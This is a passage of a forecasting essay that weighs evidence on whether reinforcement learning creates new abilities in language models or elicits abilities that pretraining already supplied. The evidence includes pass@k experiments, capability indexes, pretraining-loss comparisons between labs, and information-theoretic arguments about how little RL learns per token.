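NVIDIA's researchers responded with prolonged RL (ProRL), arguing that RL can expand the set of problems a model can solve if it runs long enough under careful control. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) focus on a different obstacle, which is that RL has nothing to reinforce when every rollout fails. They estimated how many attempts a student model needed for each problem, and had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the student's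 ability. They fine-tuned the student on those solutions, then ran RL on problems of suitable difficulty.

Three rounds of distillation and RL raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points. The models became able to solve more problems, but the ideas that got them past their limits came from a teacher. The experiment therefore supports combining distillation with RL more than it supports RL alone. The result for ordinary RL agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings.

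Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, blame RL's failure to improve pass@32 on the fine-tuning that usually comes before it. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied RL at different stages. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised pass@1 on grade-school problems from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. When they fine-tuned the model on worked solutions first, RL still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that the fine-tuning had already taught the model how to solve those questions, leaving little for RL to add.

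This only partly answers Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics experiments also applied RL directly to base models. It also stops at 32 attempts, while the base models in the earlier experiments often needed more to catch up. RL did less well on harder competition problems until Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to pretraining. That increased the gain from RL far more than quadrupling the model's size did. So even in experiments favourable to RL, the result depended heavily on pretraining.

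*KARL* (2026) reports that, after RL, a search agent solved some questions that its starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that RL created a new ability, though, because a model with a 5% chance of solving a question on each attempt will fail all 16 times 44% of the time.

A small experiment in *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) is the most useful one for making sense of these conflicts. Qu trained three small language models to perform two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and drops any ten, so 8 becomes 1. The test problems required sequences of two to four operations that used both kinds.

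One of the models, Qwen3-1.7B, performed each operation perfectly on its own but never solved a combined problem in 64 attempts, and RL did not change this. After fine-tuning on 100 worked combinations, it solved 6% of the problems in one attempt and 18% within 64. The same RL method then raised these figures to 45% and 48%, greatly expanding what the model could solve. After fine-tuning on 300 combinations, the model started at 75% and 89%, and RL mainly improved its reliability, raising the figures to 99% and 100%.

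Gemma-3-1B also began at zero on the test problems, but RL raised its pass@1 to 48%. Qu traced the gain to a few training problems, 6 out of 2,000, that the model had solved at least once in 64 attempts. RL can apparently improve a model greatly from rare successes, but it may fail without any. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, improving much on the base model can take an exponential number of right-or-wrong scores. Real tasks need not be that hard, but the result shows why more compute alone may not be enough.

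Whether a gain from RL counts as elicitation or a new ability depends partly on the length of the task. One possible rule is that the base model already has an ability if it succeeds at least once in 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues gave the models up to 1,024 attempts on AIME, so this rule would count most of the gains they studied as elicitation. But if a task requires 100 correct steps in a row and the base model gets each step right 90% of the time, it would complete the task only about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it would succeed 37% of the time. The rule would count this as a new ability, even though RL only made the model more reliable at steps it could already perform.

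Experiments on short problems suggest that RL in the small open models of 2025 is better described as eliciting existing abilities in mathematics and code than as creating new ones. They don't establish that RL would merely elicit the ability to carry out a research project that lasts weeks, which has far more than 100 steps and also requires deciding what to try next. Nobody outside the leading labs can run the same test on o3, because OpenAI has not released its base model.

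### The acceleration that began before o1

If RL mattered as much as these releases suggest, overall progress should have sped up around the time they appeared. To estimate when progress accelerated, Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the best ECI score over time, using 17 data points from a set of 149 models. The slope rises from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year on 8 April 2024, an increase of 85%, which Epoch AI's headline gives as about 90%. The 90% confidence interval for the date of the change runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before the o1 preview.

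However, the method may date a sudden jump too early. The best score rose by 12 points in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the full o1, then took eleven months to rise by about as much again. The method fits two lines that have to meet, which can't reproduce such a jump, so the steeper line may fit best if it starts before the jump. Epoch AI also didn't test whether progress had been accelerating smoothly, in which case there would be no particular date to explain.

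Still, some of the speed-up seems to have come before o1. The best score rose by more than three points between February and June 2024 after hardly moving for almost a year, although the estimates for individual models are uncertain by several points. METR's measurements show a smaller acceleration of 40% in October 2024, which fits the timing of o1 better. The index modestly supports the view that RL sped up progress, but it shouldn't count as separate evidence because o1-preview, o1 and o3 set records on it.

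### One Bayesian update under two readings

Bayes' rule multiplies each candidate's starting weight by a likelihood, the probability of seeing the evidence if that candidate is the one that will produce transformative AI. Dividing each result by their total makes the new weights sum to 100%. The evidence here is that RL on checkable tasks produced large gains in mathematics, science and code at modest cost within eight months. The likelihoods are illustrative.

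| Candidate | Starting weight | Likelihood if RL created abilities | New weight | Likelihood if RL elicited them | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: pretraining | 25% | 0.2 | 14% | 0.6 | 37% |
| B: pretraining plus RL on checkable tasks | 25% | 0.6 | 42% | 0.4 | 24% |
| C: lasting learning or uncheckable tasks | 30% | 0.4 | 33% | 0.4 | 29% |
| D: no pretrained language model | 20% | 0.2 | 11% | 0.2 | 10% |

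For B under the creation reading, 25% × 0.6 is 15%. The four products add up to 36%, and 15 divided by 36 is 42%.

A forecaster who believes that RL created new abilities would not expect this evidence if pretraining were going to supply nearly everything, so A gets only 0.2. One who believes that RL elicited existing abilities would see the gains as a sign of how much pretraining had already put into the models, as A predicts. B still gets 0.4 on that reading, because much larger RL runs might add abilities that the early ones did not. D gets 0.2 on both readings, because rapid progress with language models leaves less time for another paradigm to produce transformative AI first.

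Both forecasters should therefore roughly halve the weight they give D. They both started out thinking A and B were equally likely, but one now thinks B is three times as likely as A, while the other thinks A is 1.5 times as likely as B.

A forecaster who is unsure which reading is right can average the likelihoods before applying Bayes' rule. The experiments so far might justify a 60% probability for the elicitation reading, at least for models from 2024 and 2025. If that probability is the same for all four candidates, the new weights are 28% for A, 31% for B, 31% for C and 10% for D. A loses the lead it had under the elicitation reading, even though the forecaster still thinks that reading is more likely.

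Treating o1, R1 and o3 as three independent pieces of evidence would exaggerate the update. Applying the creation likelihoods once for each release would raise B to 70%, but most of that increase would come from counting the same discovery three times. All three are reasoning models that depend on RL, and o1's success made the other two much less surprising.

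## Separating what pretraining added from what RL added

When OpenAI released o1 and o3, it did not say which base models they were built on, so better pretraining could have explained some of their gains. The two leading American labs have since released the data needed to check. Jakub Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reported the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Kaplan replied on December 4 with the losses of Anthropic's models. Forecasters can now take two models whose base models predict text equally well and ask why one ended up more capable.

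### Comparing models with equal losses

RL comes after pretraining, so it can't change the base model's loss. If two models have the same pretraining loss but one is more capable, the difference probably came from RL, other fine-tuning, or extra computation when answering.

机器之心 reports the losses from Kaplan's charts together with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

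| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The labs measured loss on different data, so a Claude model's 0.279 can't be compared with GPT-4o's 0.904, but losses from the same lab can be compared. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, which suggests OpenAI built them on the same base model or very similar ones, yet o1 scores 15.5 points higher.

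o3's loss is slightly lower than GPT-4o's, and GPT-4.5 gives a rough idea of how much that matters. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 below GPT-4o's and its score is 10 points higher, or about 3.6 points for each 0.01 of loss. At that rate, o3's better base model explains 0.7 points of its 22-point lead. The rate comes from a single pair of models, but even if it were five times higher, pretraining would explain less than a fifth of the lead.

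The three Claude models gained 10.5 points with almost no change in loss. Most of that gain, 7.6 points, came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with a reasoning mode.

AECI is Anthropic's own index, and Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configurations but OpenAI's models in public ones. However, Epoch AI's public index gives a similar result, with o3 leading GPT-4o by 18 points instead of 22.

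A later pair of models shows the same pattern. According to thezvi, GPT-5.5's loss is similar to GPT-4.5's. But GPT-5.5 Pro, released 14 months after GPT-4.5, scores 25 points higher than it on the public index. Some of that gain probably comes from inference scaling, since the Pro version uses more computation on each question.

Kaplan concludes that loss misses much of what makes models capable. As IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* points out, a limit based only on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 is more capable.

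### What an equal loss cannot settle

These comparisons don't separate RL from inference scaling. Limiting GPT-4o, o1 and o3 to the same number of tokens would show how much the extra thinking contributes, but it would also remove part of RL's contribution, because RL taught o1 and o3 how to use a long chain of thought.

A large gain at equal pretraining loss doesn't show whether RL created abilities or elicited them, because forecasters should expect such a gain in either case. Each RL-trained model in the experiments by Yue and colleagues was built on its base model and so had the same pretraining loss, but the gains looked mostly like elicitation.

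The comparisons also reflect what the labs chose to work on. If a lab keeps its base model the same for a year, all of that year's progress will come from later stages, however much a better base model might have helped.

Labs had practical reasons to limit pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. The trend in earlier GPT models implied a run of 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5. An analyst at Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and a run of that size would have occupied around half of them for three months. OpenAI also needed its GPUs to serve customers and run experiments, and researchers had found more efficient ways to improve models. Epoch AI's researchers therefore expected growth in pretraining to pause, then resume with GPT-6.

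### Pretraining gains return in 2026

OpenAI's losses did start falling quickly again. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written by Cotra and Denain (2026) for the evaluation group METR, fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra reached a loss of 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. GPT-4o's perplexity was about 2.5, meaning it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's was about 2.1.

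According to Pachocki, pretraining creates a model's abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and RL then elicit them. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. GPT-4's use of chains of thought led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared at losses below 0.8.

Mathematics is Pachocki's strongest example. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. This is evidence against the view that RL alone would drive progress after o1. It also fits the earlier finding by Du and colleagues that some abilities appear only once loss drops below a threshold.

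But the switch doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of what happened but doubts it shows that lower loss was the cause, because nearly everything about the models improves over time. The newer model could also have had better RL. A proper test would apply the same RL to base models with losses of, say, 0.82 and 0.76, then give both the same open problems. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact. The essay predicts more transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't name them, so the prediction will be hard to check.

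If lower loss were the main driver of ability, benchmark scores should have risen faster in 2026 too. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the Epoch index nor METR's own index shows a break matching the one in OpenAI's losses. Anthropic's AECI figures are consistent with this. OpenAI's best score rose by 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, when loss barely moved. Over the next 19 months or so, it rose by another 27 points, to 176.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, while loss fell by 0.141. At the rate implied by GPT-4.5, that fall alone should have added about 50 points.

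One explanation, suggested by three METR researchers, is that models may differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens, and the indexes allow flexible use of tokens. If so, OpenAI's models could have improved mostly in their use of tokens in one period and mostly in prediction in another, while their scores rose fairly steadily throughout. This would fit the figures well, but METR published it as a hypothesis in a research note, which gets less review than its reports.

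Pachocki's account could still be right if benchmarks don't measure the most important gains. A model that solves open problems in mathematics may score only slightly higher than one that merely does well on hard exams. But if these indexes don't measure abilities that matter for transformative AI, comparing index scores at equal loss is also weaker evidence of where those abilities come from.

The two scientists disagree less than it seems. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capabilities without lowering perplexity. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. They differ mostly over whether RL teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as Kaplan writes, or elicits abilities they already have, as Pachocki writes.

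### Holding later training constant

Conversely, if two models go through the same later training, a difference between them should come mainly from their base models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 nearly meet this condition because they entered post-training together. Fable 5.2's loss is 0.006 lower than Opus 5.5's (0.237 versus 0.243), and its AECI score is 2 points higher (179.4 versus 177.4).

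An unreleased Claude model from August 2026 had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's, but scored 175.8, which is 3.6 points lower. These gaps are too small to show whether pretraining or RL contributed more, but they suggest that both mattered in 2026.

The Opus–Fable pair can also be used to estimate roughly how much pretraining and RL each contributed over a longer period. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5, loss fell from 0.279 to 0.250 and AECI rose by 29.4 points. If each 0.01 fall in loss added 3.3 points, as in that pair, pretraining accounts for about 10 points, or a third of the rise. But if the true gap between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 is 4 points instead of 2, which is well within the likely error, pretraining's share doubles to two thirds. The estimate also assumes that a given fall in loss added the same number of points throughout the period. Anthropic could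 make a much better estimate possible by publishing scores for several base models that had received identical RL.

In a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the 2024 acceleration in the public index came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rate of progress roughly doubled only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist asks whether large-scale RL caused both speed-ups, reaching Anthropic about a year later.

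This explanation would favour B, but there are others. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR also found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled since October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. AI can help with pretraining as well as RL. Anthropic's losses were also falling during this period, so the timing alone doesn't favour either stage.

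### How far to trust the loss figures

OpenAI measured loss on code from its own codebase. Pretraining on more code could lower that loss without making a model much better at other subjects, such as biology. Pachocki acknowledges that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. Some of the code in newer training data may also have been written by models that learned to program through RL. If so, part of the fall in loss is an indirect result of RL.

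Two base models can also have the same loss but differ in usefulness. Kaplan lists several ways a developer could make loss look worse without weakening the model after RL, such as changing how quickly the learning rate falls towards the end of pretraining. Kaplan uses this to argue against using loss as a limit, but it also affects comparisons at equal loss, because developers might make such changes for ordinary technical reasons. This is a bigger concern for models from different generations than for GPT-4o and o1.

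Tokenizers, the software that splits text into tokens, are another problem. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a piece of code into 300 tokens and a model predicts them with an average loss of 0.91, for a total of 273. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 270 tokens, an equally good model has the same total loss but an average of 1.01 per token, which looks worse only because each token contains more text.

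thezvi notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for this. If it didn't, and the new tokenizer produces fewer tokens on this code, GPT-4o's base model improved on GPT-4's by more than the published losses suggest. Pretraining progress before 2026 would then have been less flat, and the later acceleration less dramatic. The comparison between GPT-4o and the reasoning models is safe as long as all of them use the newer tokenizer.

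Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is partly a measurement artefact. This is harder to assess, but his suspicion is more reasonable because OpenAI concedes that it held back only a small amount of data for the test. Small or unrepresentative test data could exaggerate a trend, especially if later training data happened to resemble the test data.

Microsoft reported that its MAI-2 Base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's. The two figures are directly comparable because Microsoft used the same tokenizer. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) describes the model, which it calls MAI-Base-2, as having 2.8 trillion parameters, with 80 billion active at a time. Since another developer's model also got well below GPT-4.5's loss on this code, the low figures are less likely to come from a quirk of OpenAI's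 training. This check is not fully independent, because Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property.

Anthropic's losses, which are on different data, also show an acceleration, but a smaller one. They fell by about 0.020 a year between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Mythos Preview in April 2026, then by 0.025 in the seven months to November. The annual rate roughly doubled, but that result depends on an unreleased model. Between Mythos Preview in April and Opus 5.5 in September, loss fell by 0.007, no faster than before. The return of pretraining gains is probably real, but a sevenfold acceleration may be specific to OpenAI.

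gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation for OpenAI's sudden progress. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and in about March 2026 it released two years of accumulated research in one model. It could then use computing power that had been growing in the meantime. If this is right, some of the recent pace is catching up and may not last. The difference matters for forecasts. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI's unreleased model is less than three months away from a loss of 0.70, where Pachocki expects new abilities. At the earlier rate of 0.022 a year, getting there would take about a year and a half.

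Both scientists were also arguing about how to limit AI development. Pachocki's proposed limits make more sense if perplexity tracks dangerous abilities. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including benchmarks taken after RL, which is easier to justify if loss misses a lot. These motives don't make the figures wrong, but the scientists' concessions deserve more weight than their main conclusions. Pachocki, for example, had no tactical reason to point out that perplexity misses the gains from chains of thought.

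### Shifting weight between A and B

The earlier illustrative update left A (pretraining supplies nearly all the ability) at 28% and B (RL on checkable tasks adds abilities) at 31%. The loss figures provide little evidence for or against C or D, so it's simplest to leave their probabilities unchanged and adjust only how A and B split their combined 59%.

The forecast already accounts for the large gains of o1 and o3, so they shouldn't be counted again. The only new evidence from that period is that their base models were hardly better than GPT-4o's. This mainly confirms the earlier update's assumption that most of the gains came from RL. The evidence from 2026 adds more new information, because a forecaster in August 2024 could not have known that pretraining would slow down and then speed up again.

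| Reading | Odds from the equal-loss comparisons | Odds from the 2026 evidence | New weight for A | New weight for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL adds abilities that loss misses | 1.5 to 1 for B | Even | 22% | 37% |
| Lower loss creates abilities and RL elicits them | Even | 2 to 1 for A | 38% | 21% |
| Between the two | 1.2 to 1 for B | 1.5 to 1 for A | 31% | 28% |

The odds are also illustrative. In the last row, for example, A's 28 becomes 42 and B's 31 becomes 37.2. Splitting their combined 59% in that proportion gives 31% for A and 28% for B.

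A forecaster who accepts the first reading thinks better RL could also explain the mathematics results, so the 2026 evidence doesn't change their view. The equal-loss comparisons don't change the view of a forecaster who accepts the second reading, because eliciting an ability doesn't change the base model's loss either.

The intermediate reading is the most reasonable for now. Later training clearly produced most of the measured gains of 2024 and early 2025, but that is only weak evidence that RL created the underlying abilities. The 2026 figures are good evidence that pretraining can still improve a lot, but nobody has shown how much of the progress in mathematics came from pretraining. Together, this evidence supports a small shift towards A, much smaller than Pachocki's account alone would justify.

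MAI-2 Base, which Microsoft was still post-training in October 2026, could soon provide another comparison. If the finished model scores far below GPT-5.6 Sol despite their similar losses, later training still makes a large difference at that level of pretraining. If Microsoft gets similar scores with much less RL, that would be evidence for A.

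## Testing the argument that RL learns too little per token

The loss comparisons show roughly what RL has added so far, but Toby Ord gives a theoretical reason to expect less from it in future. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he argues that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information a model can learn from each hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. That ratio is roughly right, but it's a poor measure of what RL can achieve, so it isn't a good reason to give B very little weight.

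### Counting the bits

Learning that an event of probability q has happened provides −log₂ q bits of information. A fair coin toss provides 1 bit, and a one-in-a-hundred event provides 6.6.

In pretraining, the event is the next token. GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and GPT-4's about 100,000, so a model that knows nothing gains about 16 bits from seeing the next one. Once it knows how common each token is, the average drops to about 11 bits. Later it learns to predict the next token fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that the average is about 3 bits for most of training.

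In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the event is the result of a whole rollout. If the model passes with probability p, the average information per rollout is at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The result of a pass/fail attempt provides an average of 1 bit of information when the model's chance of passing, p, is 50%. When p is 1%, a pass provides 6.6 bits but happens only about once in 100 attempts, and each failure provides about 0.014 bits because the model nearly always fails. The average is then 0.08 bits per attempt.

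A rollout of T tokens therefore provides H(p) bits, while pretraining on T tokens provides up to 3T.

| Rollout length | Pretraining on as many tokens | Ratio if p is 50% | Ratio if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 30,000 bits | 30,000 to 1 | about 370,000 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 3,000,000 bits | 3,000,000 to 1 | about 37,000,000 to 1 |

Ord takes the shorter length from DeepSeek-R1, which used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem. The longer length is his guess at how many tokens o3 used on METR's software tasks. A month-long project with a single pass-or-fail result at the end would give the model one bit of information a month.

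Ord's figure of 3 bits per token is probably too high. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, puts the usual loss at around 1 bit per token, and GPT-4o's published loss of 0.904 converts to 1.3 bits. Ord checks his figure by assuming that GPT-4 has a trillion parameters of about 30 bits each and was trained on 10 trillion tokens, which gives 3 bits per token. But earlier research cited in the Thinking Machines study found that networks can store only about 2 bits per parameter, which would leave room for 0.2 bits per token. At that rate, the 30,000 in the table falls to 2,000. The gap is still very large, so the argument doesn't depend on which figure is right.

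### Low pass rates

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel extended the argument in late 2025 to models that are still bad at a task. If an untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens learned next-token prediction through pretraining, it would see the right token every time, which provides 16.6 bits. With RL, it would learn only whether its guess was right. Since it would be wrong 99,999 times in 100,000, the average guess would provide about 0.0002 bits.

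Patel also assumes that each tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would then take four equal stretches of training, and the pass rate would be above 1% only in the last. This assumption is shaky, because scaling laws describe loss and don't directly predict pass rates. But RL does learn little when pass rates are low. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all 16 rollouts in a group will fail 85% of the time, and the model learns nothing from such a group under DeepSeek's method.

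Developers can avoid this region by raising the pass rate before RL begins. They can pretrain for longer, allow more thinking per attempt, or start with easier problems. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post that otherwise disputes the pessimistic conclusion, accepts Patel's point and uses it to explain why "mid-training" has become so important. In this stage, developers continue pretraining on text that resembles the RL tasks, so that some rollouts succeed from the start.

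Low pass rates are therefore a strong objection to training by RL from scratch, but a much weaker one to B, which starts from a pretrained model. They still make B dependent on pretraining, because if base models stopped improving, RL would run out of hard tasks that those models sometimes solve.

### How little RL has to store

If RL provides so few bits, its results should fit into a very small change to the model. Thinking Machines tested this with LoRA, a method that freezes the original parameters and trains a small correction to them. On mathematics problems, RL with the smallest standard LoRA did as well as RL that adjusted every parameter. The correction had 3 million parameters, and the model had 8 billion. One run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each. At one bit per attempt, the rewards could have provided at most 320,000 bits, which would easily fit in the correction.

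The article also says that a larger model doesn't raise the limit, because in the kind of RL that DeepSeek used, the reward affects an update only through the rollout's score. The update therefore can't contain more information about the reward than the score does. Thinking Machines notes that this may not apply to other kinds of RL. An agent that also learned to predict its observations could gain far more information from each attempt.

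*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went much further, training only 13 parameters (26 bytes), which adjusted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through fixed random matrices. RL raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 76% to 91%. With 120 parameters, it reached 95%. Fine-tuning on worked solutions reached only 83% and 84% with the same numbers of parameters, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

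The GSM8K run produced about 90,000 rollouts, so it could have provided up to 90,000 bits, but 208 bits were enough to hold most of the improvement. This counts against the view that the information ceiling limits RL.

The result also suggests that the model had little to learn from RL. 26 bytes are too few to store the rules of arithmetic, and Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only had to change its style, for instance by writing longer answers. Some of the gain may be even more superficial. In their second set of experiments, which takes its baseline from another team's evaluation, the same model scores 88.2% on GSM8K before RL instead of 76%. Scores on harder tests still improved in those experiments, and training 196 parameters gave 87% of the average gain from full training across six benchmarks. The Llama models they tried needed about ten times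 as many trained parameters as Qwen for the same result, possibly because Qwen had seen similar problems in pretraining.

So the experiment supports the elicitation interpretation for small models and mathematics, as the pass@k results of Yue and colleagues did. A forecaster who has already updated on those results should update only slightly further on this one.

### Why a few bits can do a lot

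R1-Zero is the clearest case against equating the bits a model gets from training with the ability it gains. RL raised its AIME score by 62 points, even though its 5.3 million rollouts provided at most one bit each, less than a megabyte in total. By Ord's estimate of 3 bits per token, pretraining had offered its base model about 44 trillion bits, or eight million times as many.

Ord anticipates much of this. He stresses that his figures are upper limits and that a model may learn less from either kind of training. He also acknowledges that a developer could give partial credit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory provide 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Bits also differ in value, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly ever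 does.

The last of these concessions weakens the argument most, and *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* builds a theory on it. Most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to any given task, so the useful signal is mixed in with adjustments for predicting everything else. A reward provides very little information, but all of it concerns the task. The post presents this as speculation, but it does explain why fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts works less well than RL, even though fine-tuning counts every token towards the loss.

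Counting bits also leaves out what a learner can work out by computation. The rules of Go fit on a page, and a program that checks formal proofs is fairly short. Someone with unlimited time could derive perfect play or every provable theorem from them without any further information. Finding good moves or proofs is hard because it takes a lot of search, which RL does through rollouts. We therefore can't infer much from the information ceiling about how good a model can become at a task with a reliable checker.

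Another reply is that RL is a way of producing training data. Patel himself, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), calls RL "a kind of synthetic data generation" in which a developer spends compute to find correct rollouts and then trains the model to predict them. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) makes the idea precise in a toy problem, where a model multiplies a string of +1s and −1s. Some of its training examples show the working and others give only the answer. For a simple form of RL that trains the model on its rewarded outputs, the first round is equivalent to next-token prediction on the same two kinds of example in different proportions.

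Suppose 10% of a model's answers show the working and are always right, while the other 90% are guesses and are right half the time. Out of 100 answers, 10 with working and 45 guesses are correct. If the model is trained on only those, the share with working rises to 18%. The odds that an answer shows working double with every round, so after five rounds the share is 78%. Checking an answer provides at most one bit, but the model ends up solving the problem differently.

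This doesn't avoid the ceiling, because the model wrote the rollouts itself. As Morris and colleagues point out, they contain no useful signal until a reward marks some of them as good. But a developer has to find a correct 10,000-token solution only once, and can then use it to train any number of later models, which learn from every token.

### Whether the gains spread

Ord explains RL's success by arguing that learning from fewer bits limits the range of tasks a model gets better at, but not how good it can become at each one. DeepMind's game-playing systems became far better than people at single games, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody had in mind, from fashion advice to Ming dynasty politics. He therefore predicts that RL will greatly improve models in the areas labs train on and much less elsewhere,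 with fewer unexpected abilities like those of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

Experiments on open models partly support this. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared six domains. RL on other domains considerably improved performance in mathematics, code and science, while logic, simulation and questions about tables improved mainly with RL on their own domain. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found a similar pattern in a 4-billion-parameter model. RL on any of four domains helped with mathematics, but logic and puzzles hardly improved except with RL on their own data.

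The results for RL on mathematics alone are less consistent. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) found that training on mathematics improved performance on code and vice versa, but neither helped with tasks that depend heavily on knowledge. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), mathematical training improved other mathematics benchmarks and left code and science scores flat. The largest models, with 14 billion parameters, got worse at logic puzzles.

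Almost any RL may improve mathematical reasoning because pretraining has already covered mathematics so well. The cross-domain study mentions earlier work in which even spurious rewards improved it. If pretraining is the reason, some apparent transfer is just RL eliciting an ability the base model already had, and it is weak evidence on whether RL can spread an ability the base model lacks.

Supervised fine-tuning can also produce narrow gains, however. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) evaluated more than 20 open reasoning models and found that those trained by RL carried their gains over to other tasks much better than those fine-tuned on worked solutions, which often got worse at tasks outside mathematics. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), which trained models to find counterexamples to mathematical claims, likewise attributes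 its transfer to RL. But part of its improvement on one benchmark came from learning the answer format, and its tests were mostly mathematical too. Supervised fine-tuning provides far more bits per token than RL, so if bits determined breadth, it should have transferred better. Pretraining's breadth probably owes more to the variety of its data than to the number of bits it provides.

That would mean developers can broaden a model's abilities by training it on more kinds of tasks. In the cross-domain study, an even mixture of all six domains improved general reasoning, with little sign of interference between them. But adding tasks takes a lot of specialist work, according to Patel. He says data companies recruit specialists for jobs as narrow as converting old files into polished Word documents, and he estimates that each skill takes hundreds of experts. Labs would be unlikely to pay for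 this if training on one skill readily improved others, although some of the spending may go toward making models more reliable at things they can already do. This evidence doesn't settle whether the supply of suitable tasks will last.

### The prediction and the 2026 record

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is the most obvious test of Ord's prediction. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable" at computer security. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained the model on security tasks, and the skills came from training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously. The model improved in other areas too, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a "striking leap" over Claude Opus 4.6 on many benchmarks.

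Ord expected major abilities that nobody had trained for to appear less often, so the improvement in hacking counts somewhat against him. But finding a flaw in software is close to writing software, and even the more pessimistic transfer experiments allow for gains between neighbouring skills. A sudden improvement in something remote from code, such as negotiation, would have counted more heavily against him. A lab that trains hard on code might also well expect better hacking, even if it didn't train for it.

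The bigger problem is that RL may not have caused these gains. *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible* lists Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus. That suggests a larger base model, though price is only indirect evidence of size. Pachocki similarly links the leap in OpenAI's models' cybersecurity ability to lower pretraining loss. Ord made his prediction when progress in pretraining seemed to have stalled, but it had resumed by the time Mythos Preview appeared.

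The prediction looks wrong as a forecast about frontier models in 2026, but it remains untested as a claim about RL because no leading lab held its base model fixed while scaling up RL through that year. If the surprise came from pretraining, it fits Ord's view of where general ability comes from.

### What a forecaster should change

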